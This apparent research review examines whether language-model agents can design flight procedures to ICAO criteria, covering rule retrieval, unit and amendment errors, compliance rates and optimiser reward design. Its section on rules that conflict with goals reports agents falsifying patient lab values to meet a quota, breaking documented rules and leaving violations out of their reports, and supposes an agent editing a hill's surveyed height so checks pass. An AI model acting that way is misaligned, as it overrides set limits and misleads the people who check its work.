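These are funding rules, not engineering criteria. A language model wrote most of the questions from 56 real ones, and the search used a small embedding model, so the absolute figures might be better elsewhere. On US health privacy rules, which have a flatter structure, the same methods found 90% or more of the relevant material. Dependencies between rules seem to make retrieval fail, and Doc 8168 has many of them.

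Given a clause from the standard, the software should return it with everything it depends on. For example, the inputs for the corridor around a turn are spread over three linked tables. If the software stops at the first table, it returns the bank angle and the wind but not the speed, and a capable model may fill in a typical speed.

Software that follows cross-references can fail to detect some of them. *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) describes a program that extracts cross-references from the EU's data protection regulation and its AI Act. Almost everything it extracted was a real reference, but it found only 84% and 87% of the references in the two texts. For example, it missed a mention of "paragraphs 1 and 2" that gave no article number. If a program found 85% of references and its misses were independent, it would find both links between the three tables about 72% of the time.

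Longer chains of cross-references also cause problems in practice. *ComplianceNLP* (2026) presents a system for finding gaps in regulatory compliance and examines 40 gaps that the system missed. In 29% of them, the obligation depended on a chain of three or more cross-references. Another 35% involved duties that the text implies but doesn't state.

Definitions can get lost in the same way, and their loss is harder to notice. ICAO's advice to add clearance in mountainous areas depends on its numerical definition of "mountainous". A model given the advice without the definition can still apply it using the everyday meaning of the word, and may not add the clearance over terrain that meets the definition but that most people wouldn't call mountainous.

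### Knowledge graphs and clause-level citation

One remedy is to store the standard as a knowledge graph, a network where each clause is a point and each reference, definition or table is a link. When a search finds a clause, the software also collects the clauses linked to it. In Ju and Lee's tests, adding the graph raised the share of questions with complete coverage from 39.0% to 43.3%. Their full method reached 45.9%, which still left more than half of the questions with at least one article missing.

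Azad and colleagues report a much bigger effect. Their system uses a graph that links figures and tables as well as text, and the share of questions on which it earned full credit was about 48 to 50 percentage points higher than the best rival's. It is hard to tell how much the graph contributed, because they removed three other components in turn but never the graph itself. Of those three, removing the program that re-ranks search results caused the largest loss. A rival system that also uses a graph retrieved evidence less well than a simple keyword search.

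Clause-level citation changes how the model writes its answer, not how it searches. Ju and Lee had the model write each claim under the identifier of the rule that supports it, instead of adding citations at the end. With the same retrieved articles, the share of citations that were correct rose from 57% to 68%, but the share of governing articles cited fell from 56.3% to 53.6%.

Ju and Lee accept this tradeoff because they consider a false citation more dangerous than a missing one. That may be right for a compliance office, but in flight procedure design a missing citation is probably more dangerous, because a reviewer can look up a false citation and reject it but has nothing to look up when an exception is missing. Citation would help more if the reviewer also had a list of clauses that every departure with a turn must cite, though somebody would have to write that list.

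### Tables and drawings

To use a printed page, software must extract its text or pass the model an image. Text extraction can scramble the rows of a table, and it drops drawings. Doris and colleagues left out the Formula SAE rulebook's few images and supplied its tables as ordinary text. Treating Doc 8168 the same way would remove the drawing that shows how to measure the distance to an obstacle on a straight departure. Without that drawing, an agent might use the direct distance to a hill off to one side and calculate a gradient that is too low.

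The software has to choose the right image, and the model has to read it. In the tests by Azad and colleagues, the 12 models selected at least one of the required figures or tables for 75% to 84% of the questions that needed one. Claude Fable 5 then earned full credit on 90% of the table questions and 83% of the figure questions, compared with 75% of the plain-text questions. Tables may therefore be less of an obstacle than people assume.

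However, a road sign is easier to interpret than an engineering drawing, whose meaning depends on which line each dimension belongs to. Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues found that models checking drawings failed mostly because they did not locate the part the rule refers to. Accuracy rose from 77% to 82% when a model first described the image in words and was allowed to reason for longer. *LED-BENCH* (2026), a test of 11 models on complete engineering drawings, reports large differences in scores between mechanical, architectural and transport drawings. A good score on any of these may not carry over to ICAO's wind spirals.

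### Was the rule missing, or misread?

A model may give a wrong answer because the relevant clause was missing from its input or because it misinterpreted the clause. Researchers can distinguish these causes by supplying the correct text by hand and checking how much the answers improve.

Doris and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 the relevant rules directly. Its score for quoting a rule rose from 0.11 to 0.70, so most of its quoting errors came from retrieval. Its accuracy at checking drawings rose only from 41% to 48%, still no better than guessing, so it could not apply the rules even when it had them. LLaVA-1.5 was weak even for 2024, which makes this result more useful as a demonstration of the test method than as evidence about current systems.

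Ju and Lee ran a similar test with Qwen3.6-35B, a mid-sized open model from 2026, giving it exactly the right articles. The F1 score for its claims, as judged by another language model, rose only from 41.1% to 44.9%. Some of the remaining gap may reflect strict marking, but the small gain suggests that better retrieval alone would not have fixed most of the errors. Adding closely related but irrelevant articles then made the citations less accurate. Retrieving more text to catch the exceptions can therefore make citations worse, and in the tests by Azad and colleagues more than half of the retrieved passages were already irrelevant.

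Some misreadings are small. *ComplianceNLP* also compares an automatic fact-checker with human judges on 200 samples and finds 16 disagreements. About ten involved neighbouring provisions, such as Article 25(1) and Article 25(2), and about four involved "should" and "shall". ICAO, for instance, uses "should" for extra clearance over mountains. Changing this to "must" in a summary would turn advice into an obligation, while "may" would make it sound optional. Azad and colleagues deal with this by labelling every passage as a requirement, guidance, an option or background, and passing the label to the model with the text.

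### Keeping the units

A number in a standard can't be used without its unit, which may be in a column heading, a footnote or the introduction to a chapter. A chunk can contain the number but not its unit. The risk is especially high in flight procedures, because altitudes are often in feet, distances in nautical miles, and obstacle surveys in metres.

The FAA's gradient formula, for example, takes heights in feet and distances in nautical miles. If the agent converts the distance to the 230 m hill but leaves the height in metres, it gets about 70 feet per nautical mile instead of 230. This error is dangerous because 70 is well under the standard 200, so the hill appears to need no special treatment.

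One AutoFPDesigner agent plans in kilometres and the next works in metres, but the prompts reduce the risk of unit errors by giving the unit beside the distance. Doris and colleagues told their models that every dimension in the drawings was in millimetres. This was sensible, but it means the test can't show whether a model would have kept track of the units unaided. They also recorded one model reading 0.9 as 9. No published benchmark of engineering standards appears to count unit errors separately.

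### Using the amendment in force

Finally, the date of a standard can be lost. An agent should work from the text in force, but its document store may hold several editions of the same standard. An amended clause usually shares nearly all its words with the old one, so a search by meaning will rank the two about equally. If ICAO changed the 75 m minimum, an agent might retrieve the old figure, the new one or both. The FAA also circulates proposed changes to TERPS that look much like the order itself, and an agent that retrieved one could design to criteria that have not been adopted.

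The applicable text also depends on the country, because the binding criteria are those the State has approved. In *ComplianceNLP*, 21% of the missed gaps existed only under a particular country's version of the rules.

People also confuse versions of a document. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a review of definitions in standards and regulations, found publications that had accidentally cited the wrong version, which left it unclear which definition applied. Zhu and colleagues' reference list gives the 2018 edition of Doc 8168's Volume I, which covers how crews fly procedures, but the design criteria are in Volume II. This may be only an error in the bibliography, but the published prompts don't specify a volume, edition or amendment, so a reviewer can't tell which text the 15-degree rule came from. The system also copies from existing procedures, some of which may follow criteria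 that ICAO has since changed.

An obvious precaution is to label each passage with its edition, effective date and country and, before searching, to exclude any that are not in force. Ju and Lee's graph would also be easy to rebuild after an amendment, because fixed rules extract the links without a language model. Nobody seems to have measured how often models apply superseded clauses or how much such labels help.

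### What aviation bodies report

Aviation authorities have started to use language models, but mostly on operational notices rather than design criteria. ICAO's *Application Research and Exploration of Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Information* (2026), a paper that China presented to a regional task force in May, describes three uses. One system answers questions about China's official aeronautical information. Another helps staff write notices to pilots by comparing each draft with similar earlier ones. A third condenses crews' preflight bulletin to three to five pages.

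China reports hallucinations and unstable outputs, but also "a high level of consistency" in early controlled tests, and gives no figures. *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026), a set of 300 multiple-choice questions on ICAO and FAA rules, airport ground operations and related topics, could be used to produce some. However, Brooker and Hughes intend it for uses of AI that are not safety-critical. The correct answer is also among the options the model is given, so a good score would not show that the model could find an exception by itself.

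In China's trials, staff receive the complete bulletin as well as the summary, and every model output must be verified. Both precautions matter because someone who reads only the summary can't tell whether it has left something out.

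## How often do agents break written rules that they have been given?

An agent may break a rule even when it receives the complete text, with exceptions and units. Published rates of rule-breaking range from zero to more than 90%, depending on the model, the kind of rule, and whether the rule interferes with the task.

### What a rule in a prompt does

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities. A rule in the prompt makes compliant text more likely, but it doesn't reduce the probability of a violation to zero.

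Suppose a model's first waypoint would fall outside ICAO's 15-degree limit 40% of the time without the rule in the prompt and 2% of the time with it. An authority that ordered 500 designs with the rule in the prompt would still get about ten that break it. Setting the software to always pick the most likely token makes the output more repeatable, but if the most likely bearing breaks the limit, the model will produce that bearing every time.

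Training and written reasoning also affect how often agents follow a rule, as they did for AutoFPDesigner with this same rule. Where the requirements appear in the input matters too. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews a test of long conversations in which repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share that models met by 22 percentage points.

Such effects don't carry over reliably between models. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) gave five models up to 160 rules, either as standing instructions or in the user's message. With 160 rules, moving them to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash. An authority would therefore need to retest its prompt whenever it changed models.

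### How small error rates add up

A flight procedure has to meet all its criteria, and most criteria apply more than once. A departure with seven legs and five obstacles to check on each requires applying the clearance rule alone 35 times, so 100 rule applications is a modest estimate for a whole design. If a model applies a rule correctly with probability p each time, and its errors are independent, it gets all n applications right with probability pⁿ.

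| Each rule application correct | All 10 correct | All 40 correct | All 100 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 67% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99% |

If a design requires 100 rule applications and errors are independent, a model that applies each rule correctly 99% of the time produces a fully compliant design in only 37% of cases. For 99% of designs to be fully compliant, the model can make only about one error in 10,000 applications.

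Treating rule violations as independent is only an approximation. If an agent follows each of 100 rules in 99% of designs, the share of fully compliant designs could be anywhere from 0%, if every design breaks exactly one rule, to 99%, if all the violations fall in the same 1% of designs.

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) measured how errors combine by asking 15 models for short texts that obeyed between one and 12 rules at once, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. A program checked every rule. With eight rules, the models met any given rule about 41% of the time but met all eight only 5.7% of the time.

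Raising 41% to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%, so the pooled result is much better than the simple formula predicts. Differences between the models probably explain most of this, because a few strong ones supply most of the successes. Vasileva also found that failures within each model were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.07.

The limited correlation came from shared features of the text. For instance, a text with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that depends on that number. Errors in flight procedures can be linked in the same way. The clearance, the required height and the climb gradient all depend on the distance to the 230 m hill, so one wrong distance makes all three wrong. When errors cluster like this, more designs are free of errors than the formula predicts.

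Failures can cluster strongly. In a test with images described in Vasileva's earlier abstract, the correlation between failures was 0.89, mostly because a model that misperceived the scene got everything wrong together. A design agent that reads terrain from a chart might fail in the same way.

The formula is too optimistic in assuming that p stays constant. In Vasileva's tests, the average success rate per rule was about 72% when there was only one rule, and each additional rule reduced that rate by about 8% of its previous value. Asking the models to plan first didn't help. Letting them correct their own work, or taking the best of five attempts, allowed them to handle only one or two more rules.

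### The kind of rule matters more than the number

The most favourable results come from a very simple kind of rule. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) built IFScale, a test in which models must write a business report that includes every word on a list, exactly as given. They lengthened the list from 10 words to 500. At 500, the best of 20 models included 68% of the words. As the list grew, models mostly erred by leaving words out rather than using near variants, and with mid-length lists they were more likely to include words near the top.

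Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a May 2026 repeat of the test. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI agents, had to lengthen the list. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. This is a big improvement in a year, although 99% of 5,000 still leaves out about 50 words. On longer lists, GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and returned a message that the request was impractical.

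GPT-5.5 was also the strongest model in Vasileva's tests, but it met every rule less than half the time once there were seven. A model that can include nearly 5,000 required words can still fail on seven rules about structure. Structural rules are harder because the model has to keep track of the whole text as it writes, for example to produce an exact number of paragraphs or make each sentence longer than the last. It can include a required word at any point and then move on. As Vasileva added more rules, reliability fell twice as fast for rules about structure as for rules about words.

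*When Instructions Multiply* (2025) shows a similar split with one rule at a time, as GPT-4o avoided commas every time but produced a specific character count only 62% of the time. If a model meets one rule 62% of the time, it can't meet a set of rules that includes it more often than that. Most of the criteria in Doc 8168 are closer to the counting rules. For example, whether a leg is long enough for a turn depends on the speed, the bank angle and the turns at both ends.

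Recent models also have trouble with mixed sets of rules. Eliav combined requirements on length, paragraphs and wording with lists of words to include or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule 94% of the time when given 10 rules, 24% with 40 and never with 80. Small error rates per rule compound as rules are added. If the model's errors were independent, its success rate per rule would have fallen only from 99.4% with 10 rules to 96.5% with 40.

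Some of the decline in such tests may come from rules competing with each other, as when a short essay has limited room for required words. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) found in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* that tension between instructions is an important reason performance falls as their number grows. Design criteria interact too. Turning the route away from a hill may remove one obstacle problem but bring in the 75 m minimum clearance, and so require a steeper climb over the next hill.

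How researchers check the answers also affects the rates. Kutomanov's review cites work by Harada and colleagues in which models received ten instructions at once. Another language model, acting as judge, passed 66% of the answers, while a program that tested each instruction passed 21%. Jaroslawicz, Vasileva and Eliav all checked compliance with programs, so their figures don't depend on a model's judgment.

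### Agents that work to a written policy

Designing a route with tools is more like the simulated customer service tasks in tau2-bench than like writing an essay under constraints. The agent receives a policy document in ordinary language, some tools that only look up data, and others that change it. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), the agent succeeds if it leaves the database in the right final state and meets requirements on what it tells the customer.

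*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) uses this benchmark partly because the policy requires the agent to refuse in many of the tasks. A design agent also needs to be able to refuse. If no compliant route to LUVEN exists, it should report this and stop.

Checking only the final state can miss violations along the way. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) rechecked runs from the successor, tau3-bench, because the existing labels didn't show whether the agent had followed each policy. GLM-4.7-Flash broke at least one policy in 123 of 164 runs (75%), and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 151 of 163 (93%). Both are fairly small models, so larger ones may do much better. Checking for violations along the way also suits flight procedures, because ICAO requires the designer to try rerouting before raising the climb gradient, and an agent that skipped this step could still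 pass a test of the finished route alone.

*MANTRA* (2026) also checks agents step by step. It ran six models five times on each of 285 tasks with procedural manuals, and none reached very high compliance. Weaker models often changed data before looking anything up. The tasks from the original tau-bench were the hardest for every model even though they had shorter manuals and fewer tools, apparently because the tools were more complex. Using only a short extract from Doc 8168 may therefore not make the agent's task easy.

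Manuals for agents also contain many if-then rules. AgentIF, another benchmark in Kutomanov's review, uses instructions from real agent applications, including conditional ones. The best model in the original tests fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions.

Two older benchmarks cover parts of a designer's work. *SOPBench* (2025) tests whether agents follow standard operating procedures when they use tools. It also lists RuleArena (2024), a set of 816 problems that test reasoning with rules. RuleArena is closer to the clearance arithmetic, since a model has to find the rules that apply to a case and calculate the result. It is useful as history, but scores from 2024 are a poor guide to current models, which are much better at arithmetic.

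### When the rule gets in the way of the goal

In most of these tests, an agent could both follow the rules and finish the task. In design work, the two often conflict. An airline might want a departure that heavy aircraft can fly at the standard 3.3% climb gradient, while the 230 m hill requires 3.7% and the airspace leaves no room to fly around it.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios in which a rule conflicts with a target. In one, an agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and must invite only those who meet the medical criteria. The trial needs 50 patients, but only 30 qualify. Another 25 have a lab result of 10.5, above the limit of 10.0. One model overwrote those 25 results with lower values, on the grounds that they "might be data entry errors", and met the quota.

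An agent that can edit the obstacle data could likewise change a hill's recorded height. If it treated the surveyed 230 m as an error and entered 200 m, the standard gradient would pass every later check that used the edited file.

Li and colleagues ran each scenario in two versions. In one, the user demands the result, and in the other, the user only mentions a target that would be good to reach. Four language models judged each run, but a model's verdicts on its own runs didn't count. The figures below give the share of runs in which the agent intentionally broke a constraint.

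| Model | User demands the result | User mentions a target | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 25.0% | 21.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 22.5% | 27.5% | 25.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 45.0% | 27.5% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.5% | 45.0% | 43.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 69.2% | 56.4% | 62.8% |

The zero failure rate is encouraging, but it comes from 40 scenarios, and Li and colleagues calculate that it is compatible with a true rate of up to 8.8%. Newer models did not reliably do better than their predecessors, as the failure rate fell in five product families and rose in four. Some models also condemned their own conduct when asked about it afterwards, so they had broken the rules despite being able to recognise the violation.

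A pass decided by judges is also weaker evidence than one decided by a program. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used software to check whether the agent had changed something that the rule protected. It tested 12 open models, which anyone can download and run, on 97 scenarios set in seven invented organisations. In each scenario, the agent can complete the task only by breaking a rule. The correct behaviour is to do what the rule allows, then stop and report.

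The models broke a rule in 4.7% of runs on average when the user stated it in the instruction, and in 32.2% when the same rule appeared only in an internal document that the task pointed to. Adding an instruction to see the task through, and sending the agent back to work whenever it stopped early, raised the two rates to 8.5% and 43.6%.

The agents had usually seen the rule they broke. In 98% of the violations in the document version under this pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. In 87 of 98 such runs sampled, the agent wrote the rule down in its reasoning before breaking it. Agents usually justified the violation by citing the user's goal. Many also took an emergency route that the document allowed only under conditions that didn't apply, and their final reports often left the violation out.

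A design agent that looks up Doc 8168 with a search tool finds the design criteria in a document, and these models obeyed rules in documents much less often. Copying the binding criteria into the user's instruction might help, but it would lengthen the instruction and bring back the problems of large sets of rules. Nobody seems to have tested either arrangement with design criteria.

Violation rates also varied widely between models. With the pressure to finish, gpt-oss-120b broke the document rule in 90% of runs and GLM 5.3 in 1%. Even without that pressure, six models broke it in at least 50% of runs and the other six in at most 6%. Every scenario contained a conflict, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work. A design agent would meet such conflicts mainly at difficult airports, where a violation is also most dangerous.

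### An air traffic control test with five prompts

Two aviation studies come closer to flight procedure design, though neither tests it. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in the role of controller, using a real sightseeing flight around San Francisco Bay. Each model received the pilot's radio calls one at a time, and the study compared its 36 replies with those of the real controllers.

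The experiment used five prompts with progressively more rules, each including the same short guide to radio phrasing. Half of the conversations also included a full transcript of a different flight as an example. The conversation history contained either the model's own earlier replies or the real controllers' replies. Ghazanfari and colleagues ran every combination three times per model, which gave 540 conversations.

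The table shows how closely the replies matched the real ones when the models had the example flight. The measure, ROUGE-L, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when more of the words match in the same order.

| What the prompt contains | Own earlier replies | Real controllers' earlier replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A controller's role | 0.244 | 0.244 |
| 2. Local airport, runway and frequencies | 0.243 | 0.230 |
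| 3. Priorities, starting with safety | 0.243 | 0.224 |
| 4. Strict rules, permitted frequencies and common mistakes | 0.216 | 0.238 |
| 5. Scripted replies and further prohibitions | 0.159 | 0.224 |

Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that adding constraints eventually hurts performance. With the fifth prompt, models got stuck repeating "Roger", because each "Roger" in the history made another more likely. Replacing the history with real transmissions largely fixed this.

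The published prompts suggest another explanation. The fifth prompt scripts 31 replies, 15 of which are just "Roger." It requires that reply when the pilot confirms staying "at or below 1400", though the real controller at that point ended radar service and sent the aircraft to Hayward tower. Ghazanfari and colleagues present a model's "Roger" here as a failure. If the example comes from the fifth prompt, as their discussion implies, the model was following its instructions.

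When given the real history, a model gave the correct handoff at the same turn, which would have meant breaking the rule in its prompt. The earlier transmissions would then have outweighed an explicit order, as one would expect if a rule only shifts probabilities.

The fifth prompt also contradicts itself. After the pilot answers "Ident", one line requires "Roger." and another requires permission to enter the controlled airspace, so no model could obey both. The prompt also prohibits inventing altimeter settings. The real controllers gave these settings, so a model that obeyed would lose points for leaving them out. The study therefore measures how closely the models' replies resembled the controllers' on one flight. It can't give a compliance rate, and it doesn't show that consistent, correct rules make agents worse.

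Its findings on content are more useful. GPT-5.5, acting as judge, gave the replies about 4.1 out of 5 for brevity and for handling the aircraft's callsign, but only 2.1 for operational correctness. A human expert scored 180 of the replies more generously, giving them 3.8 for correctness compared with GPT-5.5's 2.9 for the same replies. Both rated correctness lowest, though the expert could see GPT-5.5's scores and may have been influenced by them.

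The models struggled partly because they had no radar or live traffic data. But a wrong reply that sounds right is particularly dangerous, because people tend to check fluent work less carefully. A neatly drawn procedure with a climb gradient of 3.6% instead of 3.7% would pose the same danger.

### Flight prediction in *PilotBench*

*PilotBench* tests how well 41 language models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, predict an aircraft's next position and attitude from recent flight data. It uses 708 segments from real flights in light aircraft. Half of its score for following instructions depends on filling in every field, 30% on whether the values are valid, and 20% on the format, so the score is less demanding than its name suggests.

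Qwen3-32B, the best model overall, had a combined score of 97 out of 100, although 8.5% of its values were invalid. GLM-4-9B-Chat filled in every field in the right format and scored 70, but only 0.7% of its values were valid. Anyone who read only the combined score would think that GLM-4-9B-Chat followed most of its instructions.

A second comparison tested GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B against specialised forecasting programs. The best program had an average error of 7.0, against 11.3 to 13.6 for the language models (the measure has no stated unit, so the figures are useful only for comparison). The gap was widest in climb and approach, the phases that departure and approach procedures guide aircraft through. In those phases, the language models' error rose above 13, while the best program's stayed below 8.

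When the models had to reason through the flight physics before answering, their rate of safety violations fell by about a quarter. Worked examples mainly improved accuracy and format. With physics reasoning, Qwen3-32B kept its violation rate below 0.8%. That is low for a single prediction, but if errors were independent, a rate of 0.8% would leave only 45% of designs with 100 predictions free of violations.

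### Better models and human error

Results on the simplest tasks give fairly strong grounds for optimism. In about a year, the best models went from including two thirds of 500 required words to including all of them. Claude Opus 4.7 broke no constraints in 80 runs under pressure, and GLM 5.3 followed the document rule in 99% of runs. Models can therefore have low violation rates even when a rule blocks the goal, and a developer could choose a model partly by its violation rate. Models stronger than most of those tested are already available.

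IFATCA reports that professionals misread PANS-OPS, and procedures go through a second designer and a flight check because the first designer makes mistakes. An agent could therefore match a human draft without being perfect. But the benchmarks don't give a human score on the same tasks, and none of these sources reports how often a human designer's first draft breaks a criterion. Without that figure, nobody can say whether a 1% error rate per rule would be better or worse than current practice.

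None of these benchmarks gives an agent a set of geometric design criteria, with their tables and exceptions, and then checks the finished design against each clause. The closest substitutes test word counts, refunds, radio calls and short flight predictions. A suitable test would have the agent design several hundred departures over varied terrain, include some with no compliant solution, and count errors per rule application and per design. It would also repeat the designs with the criteria in the instruction and in a searchable document, since that change alone multiplied the violation rate by about seven in Lee and colleagues' office tasks.

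## How does an objective function encode the same standard?

Most automated methods before AutoFPDesigner rely on optimisers, programs that search for the design that minimises a quantity such as route length, fuel use or noise. An optimiser works only with numbers, so a programmer first translates the criteria into arithmetic.

*A Novel Methodology for Optimizing Instrument Approach Procedures* (Andrić, Netjasov and Nikolić, 2024) gives one of the fuller translations of the standard. Its model designs LPV approaches, in which satellite signals guide the aircraft down about as well as an instrument landing system would. The paper also lists ten earlier studies of approach optimisation, going back to 2006, six of which minimised noise.

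### Turning a procedure into numbers

An optimiser's decision variables are the quantities it may change, which usually include waypoint positions, altitudes and turn sizes. Andrić and colleagues use 15 variables. For example, the final approach can start 3 to 5 nautical miles out, in steps of 0.1, and the route can turn by up to 90°, in steps of 5°, as it enters the intermediate segment.

The program constructs the route and its protection areas from any set of values, then finds the obstacles inside those areas and calculates the lowest safe altitudes. It applies most of the Doc 8168 criteria at this stage. These criteria require a clearance of 300 m in the initial segment and 150 m in the intermediate segment, and a different construction for turns of more than 30°. A design is feasible if its legs are long enough for its turns, its altitudes clear the obstacles, and its missed approach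 climbs steeply enough.

The cost measures how complicated the approach is for the crew. Each variable has an ideal value and a worst permitted value, and adds

weight × (distance from the ideal / distance between the ideal and the worst)

One variable is the obstacle clearance height, below which the crew may not descend without seeing the runway. Its ideal value is 200 feet, its worst is 1,000 feet, and its weight is 15. In a test with 15 obstacles, the best design had a height of 424 feet, which added 15 × 224 / 800 = 4.2 points. A 45° turn with a weight of 6 added another 3. The design scored 19.31 in total, on a scale from 0 (ideal) to 100 (worst).

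The variables can be combined in about 1.1 × 10²² ways, so a computer that tested a billion designs a second would need roughly 350,000 years to try them all. Andrić and colleagues therefore use a search method inspired by foraging bees. The program keeps several copies of a design, changes each at random, recalculates the scores and tends to replace the poorer designs with copies of the better ones. The test with 15 obstacles took about 18 minutes. A random search can find good designs but can't prove that any of them is the best.

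### Penalties and hard constraints

Many of the designs that a search tries will break a rule, and the programmer has to decide how to treat them. One option is a penalty, an amount added to the cost that grows with the violation. Suppose route A is 40 km long but passes 10 m too low over a hill, while route B is 43 km long and has full clearance. The programmer defines

cost = length + weight × shortfall

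The outcome depends on the weight:

| Weight, in km per metre | Cost of route A | Cost of route B | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41 | 43 | A, which breaks the rule |
| 0.3 | 43 | 43 | Either |
| 0.5 | 45 | 43 | B |

With any weight under 0.3 km per metre, the optimiser picks the unsafe route. This break-even weight is the length of the detour divided by the shortfall, so it varies from place to place. If the detour were 12 km, the weight would have to exceed 1.2. If the detour were still 3 km but route A were only 1 m too low, the weight would have to exceed 3, because a smaller shortfall needs a larger weight for the same detour. A weight that enforces the clearance at one airport can therefore fail to enforce it at another.

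A hard constraint makes the program reject route A no matter how much distance it saves. A mandatory clearance works the same way under ICAO's criteria.

Andrić and colleagues get much the same ranking from a very large penalty. Each broken constraint adds 1,000 points, and the complexity score can't exceed 100, so every compliant design ranks above every non-compliant one. But the penalty is the same for a shortfall of 1 m as for one of 100 m, so the score gives the search no information about which designs are close to complying.

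A penalty method also returns a design when it has found nothing compliant. In one test, Andrić and colleagues placed five obstacles beyond the start of the runway, where they affect the missed approach. The smallest version of the search, with three "bees", finished with a score of 1,000, which means the design broke one constraint, and repeated runs did no better. Versions with five and ten bees found a compliant design that scored 9.52, but readers can't check its route because the published table of solutions repeats the obstacle-free design in that row. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no compliant procedure exists. The failure in this test was obvious from the score, but you couldn't tell from a score of 41 km that route A breaks a rule.

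Some models combine a hard constraint with a weighted score. *Multilayer Evaluation of Vertiport Departure Directions Under Urban Obstacles and Wind* first excludes every direction whose protected corridor is obstructed, then ranks the rest by their obstacle margins and the local wind. Changing the weights shifts the preferred direction but can't bring back one that the corridor test has excluded. The score also separates two compliant directions when one passes much closer to the buildings, which a pass-or-fail test can't do.

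### From genetic algorithms to path planning

In 2015, Hasegawa, Tsuchiya and Mori used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of designs and repeatedly combines and alters the better ones. The algorithm varied the positions of the waypoints and the aircraft's speed over each to minimize fuel use, with the design criteria as constraints. It found a more efficient approach to one real airport.

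However, Hasegawa and colleagues took the number of waypoints and the types of leg from the published procedure, as Sáez, Toratani and colleagues point out in *A Flight-Procedure Generation Framework Based on an RRT\* Path Planning Algorithm*. The optimiser therefore adjusted a route whose structure a human designer had already settled.

Toratani and Mori presented another genetic algorithm in 2022 and produced optimal procedures for several airports in Japan. They then looked for a different method because they had to adjust the constraints and the starting guess by trial and error, and because the program took a very long time to run, especially when it checked obstacles on the ground. Procedure designers would generally rather have several workable drafts soon than one optimal design much later.

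The replacement was RRT\*, a path-planning algorithm. Sáez García, Toratani and colleagues applied it to the Japanese airports of Kitakyushu and Kumamoto in *Generation of RNP approach flight procedures with an RRT\*, path-planning algorithm* (2023). RRT\* grows a tree of possible routes. It picks a random point, tries to connect that point to the tree without breaking a constraint, and keeps the connection that gives the route with the lowest objective value so far. As the tree fills the airspace, its best route approaches the optimum. In the later version, the connections are Dubins paths, the shortest curves that a vehicle with a limited turning radius can follow between two positions and headings.

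These approaches belong to a class with narrow corridors, which aircraft and crews need special approval to fly. The criteria limit how steeply an aircraft may bank, and the program converts the bank angle into a turn radius:

radius = ground speed² / (g × tan(bank angle))

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. On a curved leg, ICAO permits a bank of up to 20° at heights of 150 m or more above the start of the runway, but only 3° below that. At a ground speed of 75 m/s, the smallest permitted turn radius is 1.6 km with the 20° limit and 10.9 km with the 3° limit. The optimiser therefore can't put a tight turn just before landing, even without a separate instruction to avoid one.

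Sáez and colleagues report that the later version quickly generated compliant procedures in several difficult settings. They leave out the missed approach and intend the results as first drafts for designers to refine in commercial software.

Other researchers have tried reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward, an objective to maximize rather than minimize. In *DRL-RNP*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a program to fly a simulated Airbus A320 along an existing approach in turbulent wind while burning as little fuel as possible. The rules covered the protection area, the obstacle clearance altitude, the speed and the descent gradient. The simulated aircraft completed the approach inside the protection area and above the clearance altitude. But because the program flew an existing procedure, the method is more useful for testing procedures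 than for designing them.

### When safety is one reward among several

In March 2025, five months after AutoFPDesigner appeared, four of its authors took part in a project that returned to using an objective function. *Intelligent Flight Procedure Design* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, uses reinforcement learning to place the waypoints of a departure from Luzhou in China. It describes safety as the primary objective, but in the final reward safety is worth up to 1 point, while gentle turns and a short route are worth up to 3 each. Noise can deduct up to 1 point.

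With these numbers, an obstacle directly under a leg reduces the total reward by 0.25 points. Each turn reduces it by the turn's angle divided by 180°, so removing 45° of turning adds 0.25 points. A change that removes more than 45° of turning can therefore raise the total reward even if it takes the aircraft directly over an obstacle.

The program calculates the height needed for the 0.8% clearance and steepens the climb to reach it, so such a route wouldn't necessarily be too low. But the reward doesn't reflect ICAO's order of priority, which puts rerouting before a steeper climb. Increasing the gradient from 3.3% to 3.7% lowers the reward by 0.1 points, the same as 18° of turning. The penalty for steeper climbs also appears to stop growing at 4.3%, judging by the range Huang and colleagues give for it. If so, a climb of 8% would lower the reward no more than one of 4.3%.

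Huang and colleagues chose the weights by experimenting with training. In the first version of the reward, safety could contribute up to 4 points and each of the other terms at most about 1. After three million training steps, the program couldn't do the task. They then divided the safety term by four, and the version that finally worked also gave more points for turns and distance. Because they changed several things at once, the smaller safety term may not be what made the difference. But relative weights chosen because they make training succeed have no particular connection to the standard.

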